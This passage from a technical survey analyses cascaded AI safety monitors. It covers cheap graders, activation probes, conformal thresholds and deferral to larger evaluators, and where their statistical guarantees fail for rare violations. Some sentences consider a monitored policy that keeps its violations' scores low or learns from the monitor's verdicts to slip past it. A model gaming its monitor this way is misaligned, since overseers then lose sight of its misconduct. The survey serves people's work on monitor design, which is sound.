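| Court opinions | 1,000 | 59% | 24.4% | 48.0% | 58.6% |
| Screenplays | 1,000 | 22% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 1,000 | 25% | 4.4% | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| OntoNotes (text) | 11,165 | 2% | 73.5% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
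| ImageNet (images) | 50,000 | 0.1% | 84.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| TACRED (text) | 22,631 | 2% | 80.1% | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| night-street (images) | 973,085 | 29% | 7.5% | 65.3% | 75.7% |

The abstract's claim that BARGAIN reduces cost by "up to 86% more" than SUPG appears to refer to the relative increase in evaluator calls avoided. On average, SUPG avoided 35% of calls, and BARGAIN with one threshold per verdict avoided 65%. Using BARGAIN instead of SUPG therefore cut the cost of evaluator calls from 65% of the full price to 35%, a reduction of a little under half.

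OntoNotes, ImageNet and TACRED raise both averages because a grader that answered "no" to every record would have met the 90% target on these datasets without any evaluator calls. On the other five, SUPG avoided 8% of evaluator calls and BARGAIN avoided 45%. These figures better indicate what a cascade saves when the cheap grader has to tell the classes apart.

SUPG met its target on average on every dataset except OntoNotes, where it missed a recall target. Its most striking failure was on a version of ImageNet that Zeighami and colleagues had altered to test it. The original has about 50 positives among 50,000 images. They relabelled 100 consecutive images in the score ranking as positive, at a different position in each test. In the worst cases SUPG missed its recall target in more than 75% of runs, although the permitted failure rate δ was 10%. SUPG rarely samples low-scoring images.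 If it samples none of the relabelled ones, neither its estimate nor its margin reflects them, even though they make up two thirds of all positives. A monitor has the same problem when the cheap grader confidently passes a whole type of violation.

### Possible and realised savings

A cascade may avoid few evaluator calls because the grader's scores are poor or because the procedure for setting the threshold is too cautious. To distinguish these causes, Hou and colleagues had the evaluator label every document in ten document tasks. With these labels, they computed the largest share of calls that any pair of thresholds could have avoided while still meeting the target. They call this share cascadeability, and the difference between it and the share a system actually avoids is the realisation gap.

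The cheap grader was Qwen 3.5 9B and the evaluator was Qwen 3.6 27B. Each task had 100 runs, with a 95% accuracy target and δ = 0.05. One of the systems, LOTUS, runs language-model queries over tables of text and uses SUPG's sampling and normal approximation. It avoided 83% of evaluator calls and met its target in 982 of 1,000 runs, while BARGAIN avoided 49% and met its target in 988. The two had almost the same cascadeability on every task, so the difference came from how they set thresholds. Zeighami and colleagues had found the opposite ranking.

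Part of the reversal probably comes from how Hou and colleagues adapted BARGAIN. They gave it symmetric thresholds, so that if it accepted "yes" above 0.9 it had to accept "no" below 0.1, while LOTUS could set the two independently. As they describe it, their version also required 95% agreement among the accepted documents alone, without counting the deferred ones, which agree by definition. BARGAIN's answers matched the evaluator's on 98.6% of documents on average, well above the target, so it could have deferred fewer.

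The totals also don't show where LOTUS failed. All 18 of its misses were on two tasks with long documents, and 13 of them were on legal contracts, where it missed in 13% of runs, above the permitted 5%. BARGAIN missed in at most 3% of runs on any task. However, LOTUS avoided 82% of evaluator calls on the contracts, compared with 11% for BARGAIN. An operator who needs the guarantee to hold for each kind of traffic, and not just on average, has a reason to choose BARGAIN even if it makes more evaluator calls.

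Avoiding more calls also doesn't guarantee a lower total cost. LOTUS avoided more calls than BARGAIN on all ten tasks but cost more on four of them, because running the cheap grader and labelling the sample also cost money. Its grader cost about a quarter as much per input token as the evaluator. The prices of JEV and GPT-6 Astra differ by a factor of about 270, so with that pair the grader's own cost would hardly matter.

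### Rare violations

An accuracy target provides almost no protection when violations are rare. With 1,000 violations among a million transcripts, even a 99.9% target, far stricter than any in these experiments, would allow the grader to miss every one. Hou and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. On two datasets, the systems' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, differed by more than 20 points when only 10% of documents were positive, and by less than three points when 90% were.

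A precision target limits false alarms but not missed flags, so it doesn't solve the problem. With 400 labels and a 90% precision target, BARGAIN found 88% of the positives on OntoNotes but only 45% on night-street. It still met its target, because precision depends only on how many of the flagged items are correct.

The company therefore needs a recall target, and recall is expensive to measure. A 1% limit on misses requires about 300 labelled violations, and finding them by uniform sampling takes about 300,000 evaluator calls. At $12 per 1,000 calls, the company would spend $3,600 before deferring any transcripts, which is 30% of the $12,000 it would cost to evaluate all million.

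Sampling mainly from high-scoring transcripts finds violations with few labels, but not the violations that reduce recall, which are those the cheap grader has confidently passed. Suppose the grader confidently passes 900,000 transcripts and the company wants to show that at most ten of them are violations. That takes about 270,000 labels, even if every sampled transcript is clean. The scores can reduce this number only if the company trusts them to be low on harmless transcripts and high on violations, which is what it is trying to check.

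Zeighami and colleagues prove a related limit for small label budgets. It applies to any algorithm that draws k records independently, never favours a lower-scoring record over a higher-scoring one, and guarantees a recall of at least 50% on every possible dataset. If a share p of the records are positive, then with probability at least (1 − p)ᵏ − δ the algorithm returns almost every record, so its precision is no better than about p.

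To see why, consider a set of the lowest-scoring records equal in number to the positives in the whole collection. Each draw lands in this set with probability at most p, so all k draws miss it with probability at least (1 − p)ᵏ. When they do, the sampled labels are the same as they would be if every record in the set were positive. To be safe in that hypothetical case, the algorithm has to set its threshold low enough to include the whole set, so it also includes nearly everything in the actual dataset.

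With one violation in a thousand, 400 labels and δ = 0.1, the probability is 0.67 − 0.10, or 57%. With these numbers, a monitor's evaluator would have to read nearly every transcript in most runs. Similarly, in experiments on ImageNet with 400 labels and a 90% recall target, the version of BARGAIN that keeps the full guarantee had a precision of 0.1%, the same as returning every image. The proven limit disappears at about 2,300 labels, but a strict recall bound would still be too expensive, because showing that only 1% of violations get through requires the 300,000 calls.

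BARGAIN can improve precision by weakening its recall guarantee. The user sets a minimum density β, and the algorithm searches for a score below which the share of positives among neighbouring records is less than β. It ignores records below that score and guarantees recall only for the rest. With β = 0.02, precision rose from 0.1% to 97.8% on ImageNet and from 2.5% to 28% on OntoNotes. BARGAIN still met the recall target on both datasets because nearly all positives had high scores. Raising β to 0.05 made the algorithm miss its target on OntoNotes.

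This relaxation is reasonable for searching a photo archive but a poor fit for a safety monitor. If 1,000 violations were spread evenly over a million transcripts, their density would be 0.1% everywhere, and with β = 0.02 the algorithm could ignore all of them without breaking its guarantee. The assumption that violations cluster at high scores also becomes less plausible if the policy benefits from keeping its violations' scores low.

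### Verdicts on a stream

BARGAIN needs the whole collection at the start, because its candidate thresholds depend on the full range of scores and each round of labelling depends on the previous one. A monitor that has to stop an agent mid-task can't wait for the whole collection. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026) describes two algorithms for records that arrive in batches of about 4,000 and can't be revisited.

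The first, SUPG-IT, keeps two thresholds, one for a precision target and one for a recall target, and updates both as labels accumulate. It collects labels across the full range of scores because, if it sampled only the uncertain middle, a badly placed threshold would prevent it from collecting the labels that could show the mistake.

Liskowski and Schmaus report that the targets held in experiments with δ = 0.2, but the guarantee is weaker than BARGAIN's. It relies on the same normal approximation as SUPG's. For the precision threshold, the algorithm divides δ among the candidates it considers at one time, but not among successive updates. It also caps the safety margin on recall, which can otherwise become very large in small samples, so the cap may remove protection when the estimate is least certain. If the precision and recall targets conflict, the algorithm uses a single threshold and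 relaxes both targets. Liskowski and Schmaus suggest replacing the normal approximation with BARGAIN's betting test, but the cap and the relaxed targets would still weaken the guarantee.

The second algorithm, GAMCAL, has no targets. It uses the labels to fit a smooth curve from the grader's scores to the probability of a positive verdict, predicts the errors and deferrals for each pair of thresholds, and picks the pair that minimises a weighted sum of errors and deferrals. This is close to Chow's rule with estimated probabilities, and it gives no bound on disagreement. With Llama 3.1-8B as grader and Llama 3.3-70B as evaluator, GAMCAL deferred 29% of a reading-comprehension dataset to reach an F1 score of 0.95, while a cascade like LOTUS's deferred 70%. On a set of scientific papers, GAMCAL deferred more, 62% against 56%.

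Streaming also brings back an assumption that BARGAIN avoids, that later transcripts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Hou and colleagues warn that adding new documents to a certified collection can invalidate its guarantee. They suggest watching the cheap grader's scores, which requires no evaluator calls, and recalibrating when their distribution changes. This would catch a new kind of document that the grader scores differently, but not a new kind of violation that receives the same scores as harmless transcripts.

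## Conformal guarantees for a safety monitor: Calibrate-Then-Delegate

A monitor on a live stream has to decide about each transcript as it arrives, using a threshold the operator chose beforehand. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique from the late 1990s, offers a guarantee for this setting by turning a model's scores into sets of plausible verdicts that contain the right one with a chosen probability. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) uses a later, related technique to decide which inputs a safety monitor should pass to a larger model.

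### The rank argument

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out in four steps. For a cheap grader they become:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the verdict y fits the input x badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the grader gives to y.
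2. Have the evaluator label n fresh inputs, and compute the score of its verdict on each.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Call it q.
4. For a new input, form the set of all verdicts whose score is at most q.

This set contains the evaluator's verdict with probability at least 1 − α. If the evaluator also labeled the new input, there would be n + 1 scores. If the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set contains the evaluator's verdict exactly when that rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). With 499 labels and α = 5%, k is 475 and the probability is 475/500, or 95%.

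This argument does not depend on the quality of the grader. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores give valid sets, although those sets are useless. It does require exchangeability, which is slightly weaker than independence. A policy that learns from the verdicts violates exchangeability, because its later transcripts differ systematically from its earlier ones. Online conformal methods adjust the threshold as labels arrive, but a cascade normally gets labels only for the inputs it defers.

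Conformal prediction needs fewer labels than a binomial bound because its guarantee is weaker. It needs 19 labels for α = 5% and 99 for α = 1%, while the binomial bound needs 59 and 299 even if the sample contains no disagreements. At α = 5%, the 95% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, so it doesn't bound the error rate of any particular threshold. With 499 labels, the true error rate is above 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets and above 6.7% for one in twenty. A binomial bound with δ = 0.05 holds for at least 95% of calibration sets.

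### Deferring when the set holds both verdicts

With two possible verdicts, the sets suggest a deferral rule. Let p be the grader's probability for "flag", and suppose q is 0.7. The set contains "flag" if p is at least 0.3 and "pass" if p is at most 0.7. If p is between 0.3 and 0.7, the set contains both verdicts and the grader should defer. Otherwise it contains one verdict, which the grader can return. This is the same as accepting inputs with confidence above 0.7, so conformal prediction is only another way to choose the deferral threshold.

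*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) studies this rule and also rejects inputs whose set is empty. Empty sets appear when q is below 0.5, which happens if the grader's overall disagreement is well below α. With q = 0.4, for example, neither verdict qualifies when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The paper interprets a set with both verdicts as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. That interpretation doesn't suit the score used here, because the inputs with empty sets are those with p nearest 0.5, which are the most ambiguous.

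The 5% error level doesn't apply to the verdicts that the grader keeps. A set with both verdicts can't be wrong, and an empty set always is. All other errors fall on the single-verdict sets, so

P(wrong | single) = (P(wrong) − P(empty)) / P(single)

Suppose 5% of sets are wrong, none are empty, and 40% contain a single verdict. The grader's own verdicts are then wrong 0.05/0.40 = 12.5% of the time. Out of a million transcripts, it would accept 400,000 and grade 50,000 of them differently from the evaluator. The conformal level therefore limits disagreement across all transcripts, but disagreement on the accepted ones can be much higher. This is easy to miss because papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for the 95% of sets that are right, not for the share of inputs that the grader accepts.

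Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used several formulas for the error rate of single-verdict sets, none of them correct in the setting where it appeared. The closest one left out the variation between calibration sets, which matters when an operator sets the threshold once and keeps it. Correcting this requires a second parameter, much like δ, for the chance of an unlucky calibration set.

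Setting α = 0.8% does not guarantee 2% selective disagreement, even though 0.008/0.40 = 0.02, because a lower α makes the sets larger and reduces coverage below 40%. An operator could try several values of α until one works, but this is a search over thresholds and carries the same risk as in SGR of choosing a value that meets the target only by chance.

### Conformal risk control and Learn-then-Test

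*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from wrong sets to other kinds of loss, such as the share of flags that a system misses. For losses between 0 and 1, the operator chooses the least cautious threshold for which

(total loss on the n calibration inputs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator assumes the new input has the worst possible loss. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists the conditions for the guarantee: the inputs are exchangeable, the losses are bounded, a more cautious action never has a higher loss, and the most cautious action always meets the target. Overall disagreement satisfies the last two because raising the deferral threshold can only remove disagreements, and deferring everything removes them all.

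This limits missed flags with less calibration data. The operator calibrates only on transcripts that the evaluator flagged, and counts a loss of 1 whenever the grader passes one without deferring. If the sample contains no misses, 99 flagged transcripts are enough to keep the average miss rate to 1%, compared with 299 for the binomial bound. If one transcript in a thousand is a violation, finding 99 still takes about 99,000 evaluator calls. The guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets.

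Selective disagreement doesn't meet the conditions, because it can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. If a grader accepts 100 inputs and gets two wrong, the rate is 2%. If a stricter threshold keeps only 20 of those inputs, including both errors, the rate rises to 10%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that can rise in this way. An older method, *Learn then Test* (2021), also works for such losses.

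For each candidate threshold, Learn-then-Test tries to reject the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds α. It computes a p-value, the largest probability that such a bad threshold would produce results at least as good as those observed. For example, suppose the target is 2% and the sample has ten disagreements among 1,000 accepted inputs. If the true rate were 2%, the probability of ten or fewer disagreements would be about 1%, so the operator can certify this threshold with δ = 0.05. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) writes out a p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is 0.82 for the same counts and therefore too high to certify the threshold. The paper also allows a sharper alternative.

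The operator can test many thresholds without accumulating false passes by using fixed-sequence testing, the general form of the fixed-order procedure for language-model judges. With probability at least 1 − δ, all certified thresholds meet the limit, so the operator can choose among them by cost or another criterion without further correction. A poor testing order can end the search early, but it doesn't invalidate this guarantee.

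### Bounding the verdicts that judges keep: Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this kind of testing to language-model judges that compare two answers, using the preference of most human annotators as the reference. Like SGR, it applies the binomial bound only to the examples that the judge accepts, so it bounds selective disagreement directly. For at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, the judge agrees with the human majority on at least a share 1 − α of the comparisons it answers.

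Jung and colleagues' cascade starts with Mistral-7B, moves to GPT-3.5 if Mistral-7B isn't confident, and moves to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 isn't confident. If GPT-4 isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict. They set each judge's threshold on the examples that the earlier judges declined, with a failure probability of δ/3. The disagreement rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one of theirs does. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most 3 × δ/3 = δ. With α = δ = 0.1, splitting δ raises each judge's minimum number of accepted examples from 22 to 33. A cascade that ends in an evaluator whose verdict is the reference needs only one threshold, which can use the full δ.

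The proof treats the second judge's examples as a fresh sample, although the search for the first judge's threshold has already used some of their labels. This reuse probably makes the second test stricter, because the first search stops where errors are common and those examples then pass to the second judge. Using separate calibration examples for each judge would remove this doubt about the proof.

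On two of their three datasets, Jung and colleagues ran the cascade on 1,000 random splits, with 500 calibration examples and δ = 0.1. On summaries of online posts, with a 90% agreement target, the cascade answered 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of runs. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold set from its observed agreement without allowing for sampling error, answered 57.7% but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. On chatbot conversations, with an 85% target, the cascade answered 63.2% and met the target in 91.0% of runs. When GPT-4 judged all of these conversations, it agreed with people on about 78% of them.

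Jung and colleagues estimate a judge's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with a different set of example preferences, and averaging its answers. They report savings of about 40% compared with running GPT-4 the same number of times, but with five prompts per comparison the cascade costs 2.8 times as much as one ordinary GPT-4 call. With one prompt it costs 0.66 times as much and still answers 60.9% of the conversations, so the extra prompts improved coverage by only about two percentage points.

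They also calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another. The cascade met its target in at least 90.7% of runs at every level they tried, though it answered fewer comparisons. This is useful evidence about ordinary changes in traffic, but not about a policy that learns from the verdicts, because nobody had trained the new chatbots to win these judges' approval.

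### The batch cascade of McKenzie and colleagues

Pona and colleagues took their data and main comparison from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use about one-millionth as much computation as language-model monitors of similar performance.

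McKenzie and colleagues' probe detects high-stakes interactions, such as those involving medical advice, where a model's answer or action could have serious consequences. With a false alarm rate of 1% on harmless inputs, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes interactions and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. The researchers concluded that the probe was too weak to act alone on decisions that affect users, but could work as a first filter.

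In McKenzie and colleagues' cascade, the probe scores a whole batch. The k% of inputs with scores nearest the median (the 40th to 60th percentiles when k = 20) go to a language model, and each one's final score is the average of the two models' scores. The researchers used the median instead of a probability of 0.5 because the probe's probabilities were poorly calibrated. For one finetuned 8-billion-parameter monitor, sending it 40% of inputs worked as well as running it on all of them.

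The median is a sensible centre only because half of the inputs in these datasets are high-stakes. If one transcript in a thousand is a violation, the median falls well within the harmless traffic, and the evaluator would mostly review transcripts that raise little suspicion. The labelling also makes the task easier than real monitoring. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded examples with ambiguous or uncertain ratings, which are the ones a cascade would most need to defer.

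Pona and colleagues wanted to address two further limitations of the rule. It cannot defer anything until it has a complete batch, and it always defers the same share of each batch, even when the second model's verdicts are worse than the probe's.

### How Calibrate-Then-Delegate works

Pona and colleagues call the larger model the expert. The name suits their setting better than "evaluator", because the expert's verdict is not the reference. GPT-4o's label is, and the expert can be wrong. They define the delegation value of an input x with correct label y as

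v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

which is the increase in the probability of the correct label when the expert's score replaces the probe's. In one of their examples, a note about a wrist scan was low-stakes. The probe gave "high-stakes" a probability of 0.05, which was right, and the expert gave it nearly 1, which was wrong. The delegation value was about −0.95, so calling the expert would have turned a correct verdict into an error. The median rule would have called it.

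Nobody knows y when a new input arrives, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict v from the same activations. An input goes to the expert if this delegation-value probe's prediction d(x) exceeds a threshold λ. Choosing λ takes three steps:

1. On one part of the calibration data, estimate the deferral rate and the error at each of 100 candidate thresholds. Discard every candidate for which another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. This is the Pareto filter. It removes, for example, a threshold that defers 50% with 21% error if another defers 30% with 20% error.
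2. On the rest of the calibration data, run fixed-sequence tests on the remaining candidates.
3. From the candidates that pass, choose the one with the best estimate of the quantity that the tests did not cover.

The method has two modes, which differ in what step 2 tests. In the budget mode, it certifies that the deferral rate stays below a limit, then picks the threshold with the best estimated performance. The test starts from thresholds that defer almost nothing, and a solution always exists because a cascade that never defers is within any budget. In the performance mode, it certifies a limit on the cascade's error rate, then picks the threshold with the fewest estimated deferrals. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none.

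The two certificates also require different data. Whether an input goes to the expert depends only on d(x), so testing the budget requires no labels. For the same reason, a certified budget provides no information about how often the cascade is wrong.

### What the experiments certified

The main experiments used the budget mode. Pona and colleagues certified the deferral rate with 90% confidence but optimised performance without certifying it, so the accuracy figures below have no guaranteed bound. The data came from four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets, each with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes inputs: 500 conversations about online harm, 500 clinical notes, 86 doctor–patient dialogues and 500 interactions with software tools. They used half of the data for calibration and half for evaluation.

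The probes read activations from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. The strong expert was Gemma-3-27B, which clearly outperformed the probes. The weak expert was Llama-3.2-1B itself, used as a classifier, which often did worse than the probes. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes input scores above a randomly chosen low-stakes one.

| Gain over the batch cascade at a 35% budget | AUROC | Accuracy |
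|---|---|---|
| Strong expert | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Weak expert | 4.4 points | 6.6 points |

With the strong expert, nearly all of the gain remained when Pona and colleagues kept the fixed batch quota but chose inputs by predicted delegation value, with gains of 3.8 points in AUROC and 2.8 in accuracy. That version also replaced the probe's score with the expert's, whereas McKenzie and colleagues averaged the two. In separate comparisons that used the same combination rule for both, the delegation-value signal kept its advantage at low and moderate budgets.

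The two cascades also differ in their training data, and this difference is harder to dismiss. The safety probe was trained only on synthetic examples, while the delegation-value probe was trained on 1,380 labelled examples from the same four datasets as the test inputs. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 examples from the target data improved their probes considerably, so part of the gain may come from better training data. A fairer comparison would also use those 1,380 examples for the baseline, for instance to train a second probe that predicts the safety probe's errors.

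The ability to leave budget unused mattered most with the weak expert. When both methods could defer up to 80% of inputs, the batch cascade deferred the full 80%, while Calibrate-Then-Delegate deferred roughly 35% and performed better. The weak expert was worse on average than the probe on all four datasets, but the inputs that the delegation-value probe selected had a positive average delegation value on each. The delegation-value probe achieved this with fairly rough predictions, whose rank correlation with the true delegation values was 0.57 for the weak expert and 0.33 for the strong one.

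The budget guarantee held when Pona and colleagues repeated the calibration on 500 random splits with a 30% budget and a permitted failure rate of 10%. With the Pareto filter, the deferral rate exceeded the budget in 3.0% of splits for the strong expert and 4.0% for the weak one.

Calibrate-Then-Delegate tests the performance mode separately, with a target of at least 80% accuracy using the strong expert and, again, a permitted failure rate of 10%. A comparison selector that accepted any threshold with an observed error of at most 20%, without a statistical test, missed the target in 43.6% of splits. Calibrate-Then-Delegate missed it in 5.6%, but deferred 45% of inputs on average, compared with 21% for the other selector. With the roughly 555 examples available for testing, the binomial test passes only if the observed error is about 17.7% or less.

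Calibrate-Then-Delegate also found no acceptable threshold in 34% of splits, and the 5.6% failure rate counts those splits as successes. Among the splits where it returned a threshold, the failure rate was 5.6/66, or 8.5%. The difference can be larger when fewer splits yield a threshold. With a simpler probe and the weak expert, only 18.4% did. Pona and colleagues report failure rates between 4.2% and 6.4% across probe designs. If that range includes this case, at least 23% of the thresholds returned there missed their target. The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure produces a bad threshold, so an operator who has received a threshold may face a higher risk than that limit.

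The performance guarantee limits the error of the final verdicts over all inputs, including those on which the expert was wrong. It does not limit selective disagreement, so the error rate on accepted inputs could be well above or below 20%. The target is also meaningful only because the datasets are balanced; as with BARGAIN, an accuracy target offers almost no protection when violations are rare.

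### When delegation value improves on confidence

Jitkrittum and colleagues' optimal rule for two fallible models explains when a signal like delegation value should help. Let η₁(x) be the chance that the grader's verdict on x is correct, η₂(x) the chance that the second model's verdict is correct, and c the cost of calling the second model, measured in errors. Keeping the grader's verdict has an expected loss of 1 − η₁(x). Deferring has an expected loss of 1 − η₂(x) + c. Deferring is better when

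η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c

Suppose a grader is right on 70% of database transcripts and 85% of web transcripts, while the second model is right on 60% of the database transcripts and 99% of the web transcripts. A rule based on the grader's confidence defers the database transcripts first, and each deferral lowers the chance of a correct verdict by 10 percentage points. The optimal rule leaves the database transcripts to the grader and, if c is below 0.14, defers the web transcripts, which raises the chance of a correct verdict by 14 points. Jitkrittum and colleagues call the second model in a case like this a specialist.

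If the evaluator is equally reliable on every input, η₂ is a constant and the rule becomes η₁(x) < η₂ − c, so the decision to defer depends only on the grader's chance of being right about x. When the evaluator's verdict is the reference, η₂ is 1 by definition, which gives Chow's rule.

Delegation value reduces to confidence in the same way. If the evaluator's verdict counts as correct with probability 1, the delegation value is one minus the probability that the grader gave to that verdict. Let p again be the grader's probability for "flag", and suppose it is calibrated. The evaluator flags with probability p, which gives a value of 1 − p, and passes with probability 1 − p, which gives a value of p. The expected delegation value is therefore

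p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.18 at p = 0.9 and 0.02 at p = 0.99. It falls steadily as the grader becomes more confident, so it ranks inputs exactly as confidence does, and a perfect delegation-value probe would add nothing beyond confidence.

A real grader's stated confidence may differ from its chance of being right. A separately trained probe can then still help by finding the inputs on which the grader is confidently wrong. The probe serves as a better confidence score, like the network that Jin and colleagues trained to rank a judge's agreements above its disagreements. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* that, when the second model's expected loss is constant, a threshold on confidence adds at most the grader's average calibration error to the loss of a rule that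 uses the true chances.

That bound is an average over all inputs, and performance on accepted inputs can be worse. Zhang and colleagues also show that accuracy on accepted inputs is at least the confidence threshold minus the ratio of average calibration error to coverage. With a threshold of 0.97, an average calibration error of two percentage points and 40% coverage, the guaranteed accuracy is only 92%. As with the conformal level, a small error over all inputs can be concentrated in those the grader accepts.

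Whether delegation value is useful therefore depends on what the operator counts as correct. A company that wants to reproduce its evaluator's verdicts needs the best available estimate of how likely the grader is to agree with the evaluator, which it can train and test on the evaluator's past verdicts. Knowing where the evaluator is unreliable can help if the company wants to catch actual misconduct, but it then needs labels from a more trustworthy source, such as human investigators, to train the delegation-value probe and certify the cascade's error rate.

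## Deferring in a middle band of scores: misuse probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade for Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using labels that did not depend on the verdicts of the cascade's own models. The cascade is meant to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Its cheap grader is an activation probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which defers uncertain cases to a Gemini model prompted to act as a classifier. Users write the prompts, so a missed one benefits a user who wants such help, not a model in training.

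### Why the probe costs so little

While Gemini reads a prompt, it computes a long vector of numbers for each token, a word or piece of a word, at every layer. Kramár and colleagues use the vectors from a layer halfway through the model. The simplest probe multiplies each vector xⱼ by a learned weight vector w and averages the results over the prompt's n tokens:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

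Training adjusts w so that attacks score high and harmless prompts score low. The better probes first pass each vector through a small network with two layers of 100 units. For a model with 8 billion parameters and vectors of 4,096 numbers (an illustrative size), the network takes about 420,000 multiplications per token. Running a second model of the same size takes about 8 billion, or 19,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model.

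The probe they selected for the cascade computes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and returns the highest one, rather than averaging over the whole prompt. They trained it on only about 3,000 short prompts and conversations, starting from 100 random initialisations, and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation prompts.

### Two thresholds and three weights

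The cascade has a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. It passes a prompt if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, flags it if the score is at or above τ₂, and otherwise sends it to the language model. The probe can therefore flag a prompt by itself, which it could not do in a cascade that escalates everything suspicious. McKenzie and colleagues also deferred a middle band, but they defined it by rank within a batch, not by fixed scores.

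To compare classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates on several sets of prompts into one weighted average. The weights are:

- 50 for the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic
- 5 for the share of attacks missed
- 2 for the false alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks

They set the threshold for the probe alone by minimising this average on the validation data, which contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The average was therefore (50 × false alarm rate + 5 × miss rate)/55, so one percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

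The weights apply to error rates, not to individual prompts, so a missed attack can count for more than a false alarm even though the false alarm rate has the larger weight. If 1,000 of a million prompts are attacks, a 1% false alarm rate means 9,990 false alarms and a 10% miss rate means 100 missed attacks. Under these weights, the two are equally bad, so a missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms.

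Unequal penalties are another reason to adjust the two thresholds independently. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a missed attack, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral, and the language model is always right. If a prompt is an attack with probability p, the expected penalty is 100p for passing it and 1 − p for flagging it. Passing has a lower expected penalty than deferring when p is below 0.005, and flagging does when p is above 0.5. Without deferral, the grader would switch from passing to flagging at about p = 0.01. The best deferral band runs from 0.005 to 0.5, almost entirely above that point, so a band extending equally far on both sides of it would defer the wrong prompts.

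To find the best pair of thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by deferring every prompt, then return prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range. Each returned prompt changes the total loss by the probe's loss minus the language model's, which is negative when the probe is right and the language model is wrong. The changes at the two ends add up, so an algorithm can always take whichever step gives the lower total loss. An operator with a fixed budget may do best by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, but reaching the lowest error never requires this, because the error of a random mixture is an average of the two pairs' errors and can't be lower than both.

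### What the cascade gained

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second model, the cascade had its lowest weighted error when it deferred about 8% of prompts, although an appendix gives about 3% for the same point. Deferring more prompts than this optimal share raised the error. At its lowest, the cascade's error was below that of the probe alone (2.64%) and Flash alone (2.04%). A cascade costing roughly one fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. That cost corresponds to deferring about 2% of prompts if all prompts cost the same to check, so this cascade and the lowest-error one are probably different points on the same curve. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost more than Flash and was a worse second model at every budget.

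The cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues warn that most points on their cost curves have overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The intervals also measure different things, since a probe's interval shows how much the result would vary with another 100 random initialisations, while Flash's shows the uncertainty from a finite test set.

The cascade's results also come from varying the thresholds and plotting the error on the test data. Kramár and colleagues consider this acceptable because they vary only one parameter. But picking the lowest point on such a curve risks choosing thresholds that look good by chance, a risk that SGR guards against.

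Whether the probe or Flash ranks higher also depends on the weights. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after finding that the classifiers missed too many. With the original weight, the selected probe had a lower error than Flash, 0.88% against 1.32%. The published weights don't exactly reproduce the error figures. Applying them to the individual error rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the probe, so Flash is still ahead, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

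### How a cascade can beat its second model

The cascade could outperform Flash because, as in Li and colleagues' comparison with GPT-6, the second model's verdicts were not used as the correct answers. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless questions resembling them, and the labels for the other test sets came from how the researchers built those sets. Against these labels, Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and falsely flagged 14.1% of the harmless cybersecurity questions.

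Consider 1,000 prompts, of which the cascade defers the 80 with middling scores. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism:

| Errors | 920 accepted prompts | 80 deferred prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Flash alone | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Cascade | 10 | 6 | 16 |

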